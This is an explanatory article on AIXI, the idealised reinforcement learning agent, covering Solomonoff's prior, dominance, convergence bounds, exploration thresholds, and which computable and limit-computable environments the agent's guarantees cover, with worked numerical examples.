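# AIXI as an Optimal Reinforcement Learner: What It Guarantees, Which Environments It Covers, and the Bias-Optimal Alternatives

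## What problem is AIXI meant to solve?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, and it builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. No computer can evaluate AIXI exactly. Researchers use it as an idealisation to study what an agent could achieve with unlimited computing time and which difficulties would remain. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) calls the framework around AIXI the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

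The problem needs to be stated carefully because most disputes about AIXI are about what it means to act "well" and which environments to include.

### The interaction cycle

The agent and the environment interact in steps. At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of all past actions and percepts. Leike's (2016) thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, supervised by Hutter, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

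A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment maps each history and the action just taken to a probability for each possible next percept. Because a policy covers every possible history, including those that never occur, it fully specifies the agent's behaviour, and researchers seldom distinguish an agent from its policy. Learning needs no separate mechanism, since an agent learns if its later actions depend in a useful way on earlier percepts.

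Leike assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The setup also places the agent outside its environment, so the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but often false for a real machine, which is part of the world it acts on.

### Value and discounting

Over an endless future the sum of rewards can be infinite under many different policies, and then it cannot rank them. The usual remedy multiplies the reward at step k by a weight γₖ, where the weights have a finite sum. In geometric discounting, the most common scheme, γₖ is the k-th power of a constant γ below 1. The value of a policy in an environment, from a history that ends just before step t, is

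V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …], where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …

Here E is the average over everything that may happen when this policy interacts with this environment. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Recent work such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses this history-based setup, with geometric discounting.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Pressing the left one gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The first press of the right one gives no reward, and after it the agent's choices no longer matter. With probability 0.6 all later steps give a reward of 1, and with probability 0.4 they all give 0. Under geometric discounting, the present step carries 1 − γ of the total weight and all later steps together carry γ. With γ = 0.9, pressing left forever has value 0.5, while pressing right at once has value 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With γ = 0.8, pressing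 right has value 0.48, so the agent should keep pressing left. This calculation adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows and averages over the possible percepts. Its general form is the Bellman equation, which holds in every environment.

So changing the discount can reverse the agent's choice of action, and Genewein and colleagues note that no scheme is uniquely correct. The discount also determines how far ahead the agent must look. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps always hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight. If the weights fall as 1/k² instead, at step t that share covers roughly the next 99t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

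A policy is optimal in an environment if it attains the highest possible value from every history. Under the assumptions above, every environment has at least one optimal policy.

### Markov environments and the general case

Most of the reinforcement learning literature deals with Markov decision processes, where the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the last percept and the current action, so the agent needs no memory. Leike points out that most Atari 2600 games fit this description if the last four screen frames count as one percept. Several algorithms provably learn such processes, but they typically rely on visiting every state many times. When there are too many states for that, as with the screens of a video game, programs learn an approximation to the value function instead. Atari games still let the agent recover from any mistake, because the same game starts again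 after a loss.

In the general problem, none of this is guaranteed. Percepts may leave out relevant information, so the agent may need memory, just as a shopper in the supermarket has to remember what is missing at home. The next percept may depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago. Nothing returns the agent to the start, and because its history keeps growing, it never faces the same history twice. The environment may also contain traps, situations that permanently lower the attainable reward and that the agent cannot leave. For example, a robot destroyed by driving off a cliff cannot apply what it learned. In the button example, the right button leads into a trap four times in ten.

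Researchers have studied intermediate cases, especially the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state follows Markov rules and the agent sees only percepts that depend on that state. This is a restriction only if the number of states is finite, because with infinitely many states one can take the entire history as the state. The general problem also assumes neither ergodicity (the agent will reach every state from every other in finite expected time, whatever it does) nor stationarity (the rules stay the same over time).

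### Programs, and guesses that settle

Some restriction on the environment has to remain, because if every past were equally compatible with every future, there would be nothing to learn. AIXI is restricted to environments that a program can describe, and the Turing machine is the standard way to make "program" precise.

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, an unlimited tape of squares that hold one symbol each, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the reading head determine which rule applies, and the rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can read any other machine's rule table from its tape and reproduce that machine's behaviour, so one fixed machine can run every program. Each program is a finite string, so all programs can be put in a numbered list and given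 positive weights that sum to no more than one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that Alan Turing constructed the universal machine to prove that certain problems have no mechanical solution. The best known today is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts exactly if H outputs that it does not. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

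We can still guess whether a program halts by running it and outputting 0 ("does not halt") at every step until it stops, then 1 from there on. The output changes at most once and always settles on the correct answer. But no program can compute, for every case, a step by which the output has settled, because checking the output at that step would solve the halting problem.

The theory of AIXI needs three grades of computability, which differ in what one knows along the way:

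- A function is **computable** if a program can calculate it to any requested precision and then halt. The number π is computable.
- A function is **lower semicomputable** if a program can approach it from below through an endless series of values that never fall. The function that equals 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest is an example, by the guessing procedure just described.
- A function is **limit-computable** if it is the limit of a program's successive guesses, which may go up and down. An example is the function that equals 1 when program p halts and program q does not: the guess may rise from 0 to 1 when p stops, and fall back to 0 if q stops later.

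Each grade includes the one before it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) calls computable quantities estimable, lower semicomputable ones enumerable, and limit-computable ones approximable. It explains that we can compute an interval certain to contain a computable quantity, but only a lower bound for a lower semicomputable one, and no guaranteed bound for one that is only limit-computable.

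The weakest grade goes back to two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, let a machine revise its yes-or-no answer any finite number of times, without requiring that anyone be able to tell which revision is the last. Gold, in *Limiting recursion*, described the same idea as an infinite sequence of guesses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to get an answer that will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough. They add that an ordinary Turing machine can approach nothing beyond this grade, although the arithmetical hierarchy, a scale of ever less computable problems, continues past it.

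Limit-computable quantities arise as soon as an agent makes predictions. The probability of the next percept given the history is a quotient of two probabilities. If both are only lower semicomputable, better estimates of the numerator raise the quotient, while better estimates of the denominator lower it.

### Measures and semimeasures

A probability measure on sequences assigns each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. The empty string gets probability 1, and the probability of any string equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. A semimeasure relaxes both conditions, so the empty string may get less than 1, and the values of a string's one-symbol extensions may sum to less than the string's own value.

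The shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output. For example, suppose a machine runs on coin flips. If the first flip is heads, it prints zeros forever. If the flips are tails and then heads, it prints ones forever. If both are tails, it prints a single 0 and then nothing. The string 0 has probability 3/4, but 00 has probability 1/2 and 01 has probability 0, so after a first 0 a third of the probability is missing. Hutter traces the gap in Solomonoff's theory to such programs, which either halt after printing a string or keep running without further output. Excluding them would require a general test for whether a program will print anything more, which the halting problem rules out. A theory that includes every program must therefore allow semimeasures.

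For environments, the strings consist of percepts, while the actions come from outside, and the probability of a percept cannot depend on later actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses some researchers' interpretation of the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Missing probability contributes no reward in the value formula, so it counts the same as a reward of 0 forever. This is the worst possible outcome if rewards can't be negative, but it would be the best if rewards ran from −1 to 0. Leike therefore allows shifting and rescaling rewards only where the environment is a true measure.

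### One agent for every environment

If the agent knows its environment, its task is planning. The optimal policy then follows from the definitions, and only computation stands in the way. With unlimited computing power chess becomes trivial, because one can work through the whole tree of possible games. (Without it, planning can be worse than slow: Leike and Hutter recall that for partially observable Markov decision processes it is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case.)

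Reinforcement learning is harder because the agent does not know which environment it is in, and more computing power does not remove that difficulty. In the two-button example with γ = 0.9, suppose the true environment is either A, where the right button leads to a reward of 1 forever, or B, where it leads to 0 forever. Until the agent presses that button, both environments produce the same percepts. Pressing left forever earns 0.5 in either environment, while pressing right at once earns 0.9 in A and 0 in B. No policy is optimal in both, and the agent can only tell them apart by pressing right, which cannot be undone. Even where mistakes are reversible, an agent must keep deciding whether to exploit what it knows or give up some reward to explore.

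Leike formally states the general reinforcement learning problem as finding a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class. He deliberately leaves open how much reward to give up in one environment to gain more in another. For AIXI, the class is roughly every environment that a program could describe, and the question is whether one fixed agent can do well in all of them. Leike considers the restriction to computable environments weak because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy holds only finite information. Genewein and colleagues call the underlying conjecture widely accepted but not undisputed, citing the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require incomputable physics.

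An agent facing the two buttons has to weigh A against B before it has any evidence. Hutter's proposal extends this weighting to every program on the list, giving more weight to environments described by shorter programs.

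## How does AIXI choose its actions?

AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory finds the best action in a known environment, and Solomonoff's theory predicts how a sequence from an unknown source continues, provided that the predictor cannot influence the sequence. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter proposed calculating the best action as decision theory prescribes, but with Solomonoff's weighted sum over programs in place of the known probabilities. He developed the idea in further papers and in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The name AIXI is "AI" followed by the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the weighted sum.

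### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior, written M, comes from a universal Turing machine U that runs on coin flips. The machine must be monotone, which means that it reads its input tape and writes its output tape from left to right and never goes back. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up at the start of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is a sum over programs:

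M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with x.

"Minimal" means that p contains only the bits U has read by the time it writes the last symbol of x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same coin flips again for every possible continuation of p.

Every program that prints x contributes to M(x), in line with Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that agree with the observations. Each additional bit halves a program's contribution, which fits Occam's razor. A string of a million zeros has a short program and therefore a high M, while most strings of a million random bits have no program much shorter than themselves. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts, and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). For a semimeasure ρ, K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program that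 computes ρ, or approaches it from below if ρ is only lower semicomputable. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed program lets each machine simulate the other.

The property that makes M useful is dominance. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure ρ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x),

up to a constant factor that depends only on U. The reason lies in a correspondence between machines and semimeasures. As *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains, every monotone machine T fed with coin flips yields a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure arises in this way up to a bounded factor. One way for U to print x is therefore to read a description of the right machine T and then simulate T on the remaining flips. The description comes up with probability of about 2^(−K(ρ)), and T then prints x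 with probability ρ(x). Their product is only one part of M(x), so M(x) cannot be smaller.

For a fair coin, T copies its input to its output. If describing this machine to U takes 20 bits, M gives every string of n bits a probability of at least 2^(−20) · 2^(−n). The factor 2^(−20) is small, but it does not shrink as the string grows.

### How well M predicts

The predicted probability that symbol b follows string x is M(xb)/M(x). Suppose a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence, as some short program does for the digits of π. Then M is at least 2^(−100) on every initial part of the sequence. Each time the actual next symbol has a predicted probability of 1/2 or less, M drops by at least half. M starts at 1, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

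In his 2005 paper on universal priors, Hutter derives a related bound. If a is the probability predicted for the correct symbol, the inequality (1 − a)² ≤ −½ ln a bounds each squared error by a logarithm, and the logarithms of the successive predictions add up to the logarithm of M for the whole sequence. The total squared error is therefore at most ½ ln 2 times the length of the shortest program, or about 35 for a 100-bit program. Because this total is finite, the errors must go to zero, so the probability of the correct symbol approaches 1.

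Solomonoff proved the general result in 1978. Let a computable probability measure μ generate a sequence of zeros and ones. Then

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1),

where the sum runs over all steps, E is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. Counting the errors on both symbols instead of just on 0 gives a bound of ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1). With probability 1, then, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The theorem does not require that the rules stay the same over time or that the symbols be independent. It only requires μ to be computable.

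Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2001) also bounds the mistakes made by a predictor that always picks the most probable symbol under M. If a predictor that does the same under the true μ makes E mistakes on average, the one using M makes at most H + √(4EH + H²) more on average, where H is about ln 2 · K(μ). For example, if K(μ) = 100 and we ignore the constant, the predictor using M makes at most about 600 extra mistakes when E is 1,000, and at most about 16,700 (1.7 per cent) when E is a million.

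### From prediction to action

M fits cases like weather forecasting, where the forecast does not change the weather. An agent's percepts depend on what it does, so Hutter gives each program a second input. A program q now reads the first action and prints the first percept, reads the second action and prints the second percept, and so on. The universal mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that respond to the actions a₁…aₜ with the percepts e₁…eₜ.

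The double bar separates what ξ predicts from what it takes as given, and ξ assigns no probabilities to actions. Up to a constant factor, the same quantity is a weighted sum of environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Here ν runs over all lower semicomputable environments. Recent papers usually start from this second form. *A Model-Free Universal AI* allows any countable class with positive weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes weights based on Kolmogorov complexity as the natural choice.

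The two forms agree because a program can take its random choices from the input tape. To simulate a noisy environment, it reads the bits that follow it on the tape as coin flips, and the sum over all possible continuations reproduces the noise.

The percept includes the reward, so each program must predict the reward too. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* uses this to handle an unknown goal. If the agent does not know which outcomes bring reward, it learns this along with the other unknown features of the environment. AIXI can therefore start a game of chess without knowing the rules or that the goal is to win.

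Dominance follows from the weighted sum, since ξ is at least as large as any single term in it. The convergence theorem also carries over, and Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in its proof. The bound is again ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1), but it compares ξ with μ only along the history that the agent's actions produce, so it guarantees nothing about the percepts that other actions would have brought.

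AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the history grows. An environment's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the percepts, divided by the sum of these products over all environments. Suppose that pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, and that their starting weights are 0.2 and 0.8. After one reward, the first environment's weight is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. After two, it is about 0.95. A deterministic environment loses all its weight at its first wrong prediction, but Leike points out that a noisy one only becomes less likely.

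### The formula

With known probabilities and a lifetime of m steps, an agent can apply the Bellman equation backwards, from its last step to the present, and pick the best action at each step. AIXI does the same with ξ in place of the known probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the entire definition on one line. In the notation used here, AIXI's action at step t is

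aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ. The symbol after each underscore is what the maximum or sum ranges over. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ selects the programs that answer the actions with exactly these percepts. For the steps before t, these are the actions and percepts that have really occurred, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out. AIXI has no other mechanism for learning.
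- The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) favours short programs. Summed over the selected programs, the weights give ξ.
- The bracket (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, along one possible future.
- Each Σ_e averages over the percepts that may come next.
- Each max_a stands for the best choice at that step, given everything the agent will have seen by then.
- "Arg max" returns the action that attains the maximum, where "max" would return its value. If several actions tie, any of them will do.

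Strictly, an average over futures requires dividing by the probability of the past under ξ. This divisor is the same for every action, so omitting it does not change which action AIXI chooses.

The maxima and sums have to alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. Suppose the environment first shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, then gives a reward of 1 if the agent's next action repeats the symbol. The alternating calculation correctly gives an expected reward of 1. Putting both maxima before the sums would give 1/2, because the agent would have to choose its second action before seeing the symbol. Hutter proved in a 2000 report that the alternating calculation selects the same actions as a search through all complete policies for the one with the highest expected reward.

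With discounting, AIXI can be defined more briefly as the optimal policy in the environment ξ. The user still has to choose the universal machine, the sets of actions and percepts, and either a lifetime or a discount. In 2001 Hutter considered the lifetime, or more generally the agent's planning horizon, the only significant arbitrary choice among these. He was unsure whether it would matter much as long as it was large.

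### When exploring pays

An example with two actions and two environments shows how the formula handles exploration. Action α always gives a reward of 1/2. Action β always gives a reward of 1 in environment B and 0 in environment A. The agent assigns weight w to B and 1 − w to A, and it acts for m steps.

If it plays α throughout, it earns m/2. If it starts with β, the first reward reveals the environment. In B it goes on playing β and earns m in total. In A it has lost one step, switches to α and earns (m − 1)/2. Starting with β is therefore better if

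w · m + (1 − w) · (m − 1)/2 > m/2,

which simplifies to w > 1/(m + 1). There is no reason to put the test off: one round of α before it reveals nothing, and lowers the expected total by w/2 compared with testing at once. So the agent either tries β immediately or, if w is below the threshold, never does.

With m = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent with w = 0.05 expects 4.775 from starting with β and 5 from α, so it stays with α. With a lifetime of m = 100, the same agent expects 52.0 from starting with β and 50 from α, so it explores.

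Under geometric discounting, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, α has value 1/2. Starting with β has value 1 in B and γ/2 in A. The condition w + (1 − w)γ/2 > 1/2 gives w > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This is the same threshold as for a lifetime of 1/(1 − γ) steps:

| Lifetime m | Equivalent discount γ | The agent tries β if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
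| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Many learning algorithms contain an explicit instruction to explore. A common one, ε-greedy, makes the agent choose a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that looks best so far. AIXI's formula contains no such instruction. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI resolves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly. The planning calculation already includes what the agent will do after each possible percept, so information is valued only as much as the extra reward it leads to. With m = 10 and w = 0.2, for example, starting with β gives an expected reward of 5.6. An agent that knew from the start which environment it faced would expect 6. The difference of 0.4 is the average reward lost by testing, since the test loses half a unit of reward in the four cases out of five where the environment is A.

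Besides these two environments, the full mixture includes programs in which β yields no reward nine times and then a reward of 1 forever, so a single failure does not rule out later reward from β. Such programs need extra bits to specify the delay, so they start with correspondingly less weight.

Complexity determines the weights, so it also determines how long the agent's lifetime must be for a test to be worthwhile. Suppose A and B are the only candidates and the shortest program for B is d bits longer than the one for A. Then w = 1/(2^d + 1), and the agent tries β exactly when m is greater than 2^d. If B's program is 10 bits longer, the agent needs a lifetime of more than 1,024 steps. If it is 20 bits longer, the agent needs more than a million.

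In 2001 Hutter expected most problems of balancing exploration and exploitation to vanish with a long enough horizon and a general enough prior. The example partly supports this. A general prior guarantees that w is positive, and for any positive w, a long enough lifetime makes trying β worthwhile. But a fixed discount fixes the threshold, and playing α never changes the weights because its reward is 1/2 in both environments. An agent whose w starts below the threshold therefore never tries β, even if it is in B and could get twice the reward. It still predicts its own rewards perfectly, as expected from the convergence theorem.

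The choice of universal machine therefore matters more for acting than for predicting. Suppose a different machine adds 10 bits to the program for B and leaves the program for A unchanged. The bound on a predictor's total squared error in environment B then rises by about 7, but the agent with two actions needs a lifetime 1,024 times as long before it will try β.

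## Which environments does AIXI cover?

The sum that defines ξ includes every lower semicomputable environment. AIXI's guarantees depend on dominance, which holds automatically only for environments in this class. Leike and Hutter call the class the lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures, and each term in that name affects which environments qualify.

"Conditional" means that, given any sequence of actions, the environment assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each sequence of percepts.

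"Chronological" means that the numbers assigned to the percepts up to step t do not depend on later actions. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent may guess the agent's next move from its earlier ones, but the guess cannot depend on the move the agent has yet to make.

"Semimeasure" again allows for missing probability, so for every history and every action aₜ,

Σ ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≤ ν(e₁…eₜ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₋₁),

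where the sum runs over all possible percepts eₜ.

"Lower semicomputable" means that one program can approach all these numbers from below. For example, suppose an environment returns nine percepts and then waits for some program p to halt before it returns the tenth. The probability that a tenth percept arrives is 1 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't. We can approach this number from below by running p, but we may never learn that it is 0.

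### Why the class includes semimeasures

AIXI's environment class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures because a program can list them. A class of only computable probability measures would seem more natural, but no program can list its members.

In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik credit the list of semimeasures to Leonid Levin. The procedure goes through all programs that output lower bounds and repairs the faulty ones. Whenever the bounds for the extensions of a string add up to more than the bound for the string itself, it raises the string's bound to that sum. If this would push the empty string's bound above 1, it freezes all values instead. A program that was already approaching a semimeasure still approaches the same one, and every other program now approaches some semimeasure. The list contains repetitions because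 there is no general test for whether two programs approach the same function.

Another program can then go through the list and add up the weighted lower bounds, so ξ is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it mixes over.

No such repair works for measures, because it would have to fill in the missing probability, which requires knowing that a program will never produce more output. A diagonal argument from Hutter's 2005 paper shows that no other method works either. The argument starts from the claim that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

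No computable semimeasure μ dominates every computable measure. If μ gives some string probability 0, it doesn't dominate a fair coin. Otherwise, a program can build a sequence of zeros and ones by calculating μ's predicted probabilities for 0 and 1 to within 0.1 at each step and appending the symbol with the lower estimate. The two true predictions add up to at most 1, so μ gives the appended symbol at most 0.6. After n steps, μ gives the whole sequence so far at most 0.6ⁿ, which is less than one in a hundred billion at n = 50. Because a program builds the sequence, the measure ρ that puts probability 1 on it is computable. To dominate ρ, μ would have to stay above some positive constant along the sequence, but 0.6ⁿ eventually falls below every such constant.

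No program can list all computable measures as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, with a way to compute each. If one could, the mixture ½ν₁ + ¼ν₂ + ⅛ν₃ + … would also be computable, because a finite number of terms approximates it to any precision. The mixture would dominate every measure on the list, but we have just seen that no computable semimeasure does that.

A mixture over the computable measures still exists mathematically, and Hutter and Muchnik use one in their proofs. Although its class is smaller than M's, this mixture is harder to compute. M can be approximated from below, but this mixture can't, for a reason that also determines which true measures AIXI's class contains.

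### Which true measures belong to the class

Every computable measure is lower semicomputable, so the class contains every stochastic environment that a program can compute. This includes any board game against a computable opponent and any Markov decision process with computable probabilities, whether fully or partially observable.

One might expect it to contain other true measures as well, ones that a program can only approach from below. It contains none. Suppose ρ is a measure and we have a lower bound for every string of length n. The probabilities of all these strings sum to 1, so the bounds for the others limit how large any one of them can be:

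ρ(x) = 1 − Σ ρ(y), over all other strings y of the same length.

If a program has shown that ρ(0) is at least 0.58 and ρ(1) is at least 0.41, then ρ(0) lies between 0.58 and 0.59, because the two probabilities sum to 1. The interval shrinks as the bounds improve, so a program can compute ρ to any precision and halt. The same holds for environments once the actions are fixed, because the set of percepts is finite.

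No algorithm can approximate the mixture of all computable measures from below. If one could, the mixture would be computable, because it is a measure. But the mixture dominates every computable measure, and no computable measure can do that.

The true measures in AIXI's class are exactly the computable ones. In every other member, including ξ, the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than one after some histories. Some of these members are computable, such as an environment that always stops after nine percepts. Others, such as ξ, are limit-computable but not computable. However, the class contains no true measures that are limit-computable but not computable, and those are the environments people usually have in mind when they ask how far AIXI's scope extends.

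### Descriptions of AIXI's scope

Hutter developed AIXI while working as a postdoctoral researcher for Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described its scope in several papers. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes AIXI as valid for environments whose reactions come from "arbitrary computable probability distributions". *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses the same words and states the convergence result for AIXI only for "recursively computable" environments. These statements agree with the class defined above.

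*The New AI* also uses the expression "(limit-)computable" where Schmidhuber looks back on his discussion of passive prediction, which covered priors more general than Solomonoff's. That remark isn't about AIXI, but a reader who combines the two passages could easily conclude that AIXI handles every limit-computable environment.

Schmidhuber's argument for the restriction to computable distributions is also too strong. He writes that we could not formally specify the environment without one. But his *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* calls an object formally describable if a program converges to it while revising each digit only finitely many times. A finite text can therefore specify an environment that no halting program computes.

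### Why no limit-computable mixture dominates every limit-computable measure

Hutter worked out systematically which kinds of semimeasure can dominate which classes. He distinguishes seven kinds, which gives 49 combinations, and derives all of them from four basic results. The combinations that matter for AIXI are these:

| Is there a … | … dominating all computable measures? | … dominating all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | … dominating all limit-computable measures? |
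|---|---|---|---|
| computable semimeasure | no | no | no |
| lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes, M | yes, M | no |
| limit-computable measure | yes, M normalised | yes, M normalised | no |

Normalising M means rescaling its predictions for the next symbol at each step so that they add up to 1. The result is a true measure that still dominates the same class. But like M's individual predictions, it involves quotients and is only limit-computable.

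The "no" at the bottom right matters most for AIXI. The diagonal argument above settles only the first row. Hutter extends it with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program halts. The extension uses the lemma that a function is limit-computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any precision.

To see one direction, suppose a program's successive guesses converge to a function's value, and we want that value to within 0.01. We can use the oracle to check whether any guess after the 100th differs from the 100th by more than 0.01, because a program that searches for such a guess halts only if one exists. If none exists, the 100th guess is close enough. Otherwise, we repeat the check for the 101st guess, and so on. Because the guesses converge, we eventually reach one that is close enough.

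For the other direction, we start with a program that uses the oracle and replace each of the oracle's answers with the best guess after running the program the oracle was asked about for s steps. Calculating the value to a given precision requires only finitely many oracle queries, so once s is large enough, all the guesses are right and the result is the same as with the oracle. A program without an oracle can therefore approach the function by increasing s.

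The diagonal argument still works when the oracle is available throughout, because it requires only that the semimeasure and the constructed sequence can use the same tools. So no semimeasure computable with the oracle dominates all measures computable with the oracle. By the lemma, "computable with the oracle" means "limit-computable", which gives the table's last column.

Hutter had already found a proof without the oracle. Schmidhuber prints it and reports that it came by email after a discussion in Munich on 2 August 2000. The proof divides all finite strings into longer and longer blocks. In the n-th block, the string that currently looks least probable gets n times its probability. That string's probability is at or below the block's average, so the new probabilities still add up to at most 1, but the ratio between the new and the old probability grows without limit.

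The result also applies to AIXI. For any fixed sequence of actions, ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure on sequences of percepts, so it fails to dominate some limit-computable measure on those sequences. An environment that ignores the agent's actions and draws its percepts from that measure is limit-computable, but ξ doesn't dominate it. AIXI therefore doesn't cover all limit-computable environments. Changing the weights in ξ doesn't help, nor does replacing ξ with any other mixture that a program can approximate in the limit.

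Hutter and Muchnik construct a particularly simple sequence that M fails to predict. It starts from the empty string, and step n appends a 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a 1 otherwise. When a 1 is appended, the string so far has probability at most 2^(−(n−1)) and its extension by 0 has more than 2⁻ⁿ, which leaves less than 2⁻ⁿ for the extension by 1. M therefore never gives the first n symbols a higher probability than a fair coin would. A program can compute lower bounds on M that rise towards its true values, so it can guess the sequence and revise its guess as the bounds improve. Each symbol eventually settles, so the sequence is limit-computable.

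### What a larger class costs

Each limit-computable measure has a program that approaches it, and there are only countably many programs, so one can give every such measure a positive weight and add them up. The sum dominates each measure, so Hutter's convergence theorem applies: if the true measure μ has weight w in the mixture, the total expected squared error is at most a constant times ln(1/w). The mixture itself is not limit-computable, so no program's guesses converge to its predictions, however long it runs.

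Between this mixture and M, some classes are larger than AIXI's and still have a limit-computable mixture. There is no largest such class, because any limit-computable semimeasure that dominates a class fails to dominate some limit-computable measure, and the average of the two is also limit-computable and dominates both.

The best known of these larger classes consists of Schmidhuber's cumulatively enumerable measures, which, like M, may have missing probability despite their name. Their definition uses dictionary order, in which 00 comes before 01, and 01 before 1. The cumulative probability of a string x is the probability that the output either begins with x or comes later in this order. A semimeasure is cumulatively enumerable if a program can approach all its cumulative probabilities from below. The probability of x itself is the difference between two cumulative probabilities. For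 example, the probability of 01 is the cumulative probability of 01 minus that of 1. Since a program can approach both from below, their difference is limit-computable.

Every lower semicomputable semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 is cumulatively enumerable, because its cumulative probabilities are finite sums of ordinary ones. Schmidhuber used a repair procedure similar to Levin's to prove that a program can list all cumulatively enumerable measures. The mixture of these measures is therefore cumulatively enumerable, and it dominates M.

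Machines that take coin flips as input produce the same mixture, up to a constant factor. The machines behind M never change what they have printed, but those behind Schmidhuber's mixture may replace it with output that comes later in dictionary order. For example, they may replace 0111 with 1000 but not the reverse.

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber recommends this mixture over M to anyone content with limit-computable predictions. This argument is reasonable for prediction, because M's own next-symbol predictions are only limit-computable, as Leike and Hutter note. A predictor that switches to the larger class therefore stays at the same level of computability.

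However, the class depends on the chosen order. Suppose a program can approach an incomputable number from below. Then the measure that puts probability 1 on the number's binary digits is in the class, but the measure we get by swapping all zeros and ones in those digits is not. If it were, a program could approach the new number from below, and hence the original one from above as well, which would make the original computable.

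Machines that may revise their output in any direction would remove this asymmetry. But Schmidhuber shows that no program, even one allowed to revise its answer finitely many times, can always determine whether such a machine's output will settle. The mixture these machines define is not limit-computable.

### Two limit-computable sequences

Dominance either holds or fails, but how much failure matters varies enormously. Every finite sequence has a program that reproduces it, if only by storing it in a table. How much failure matters depends on how fast the shortest such program grows as the sequence gets longer.

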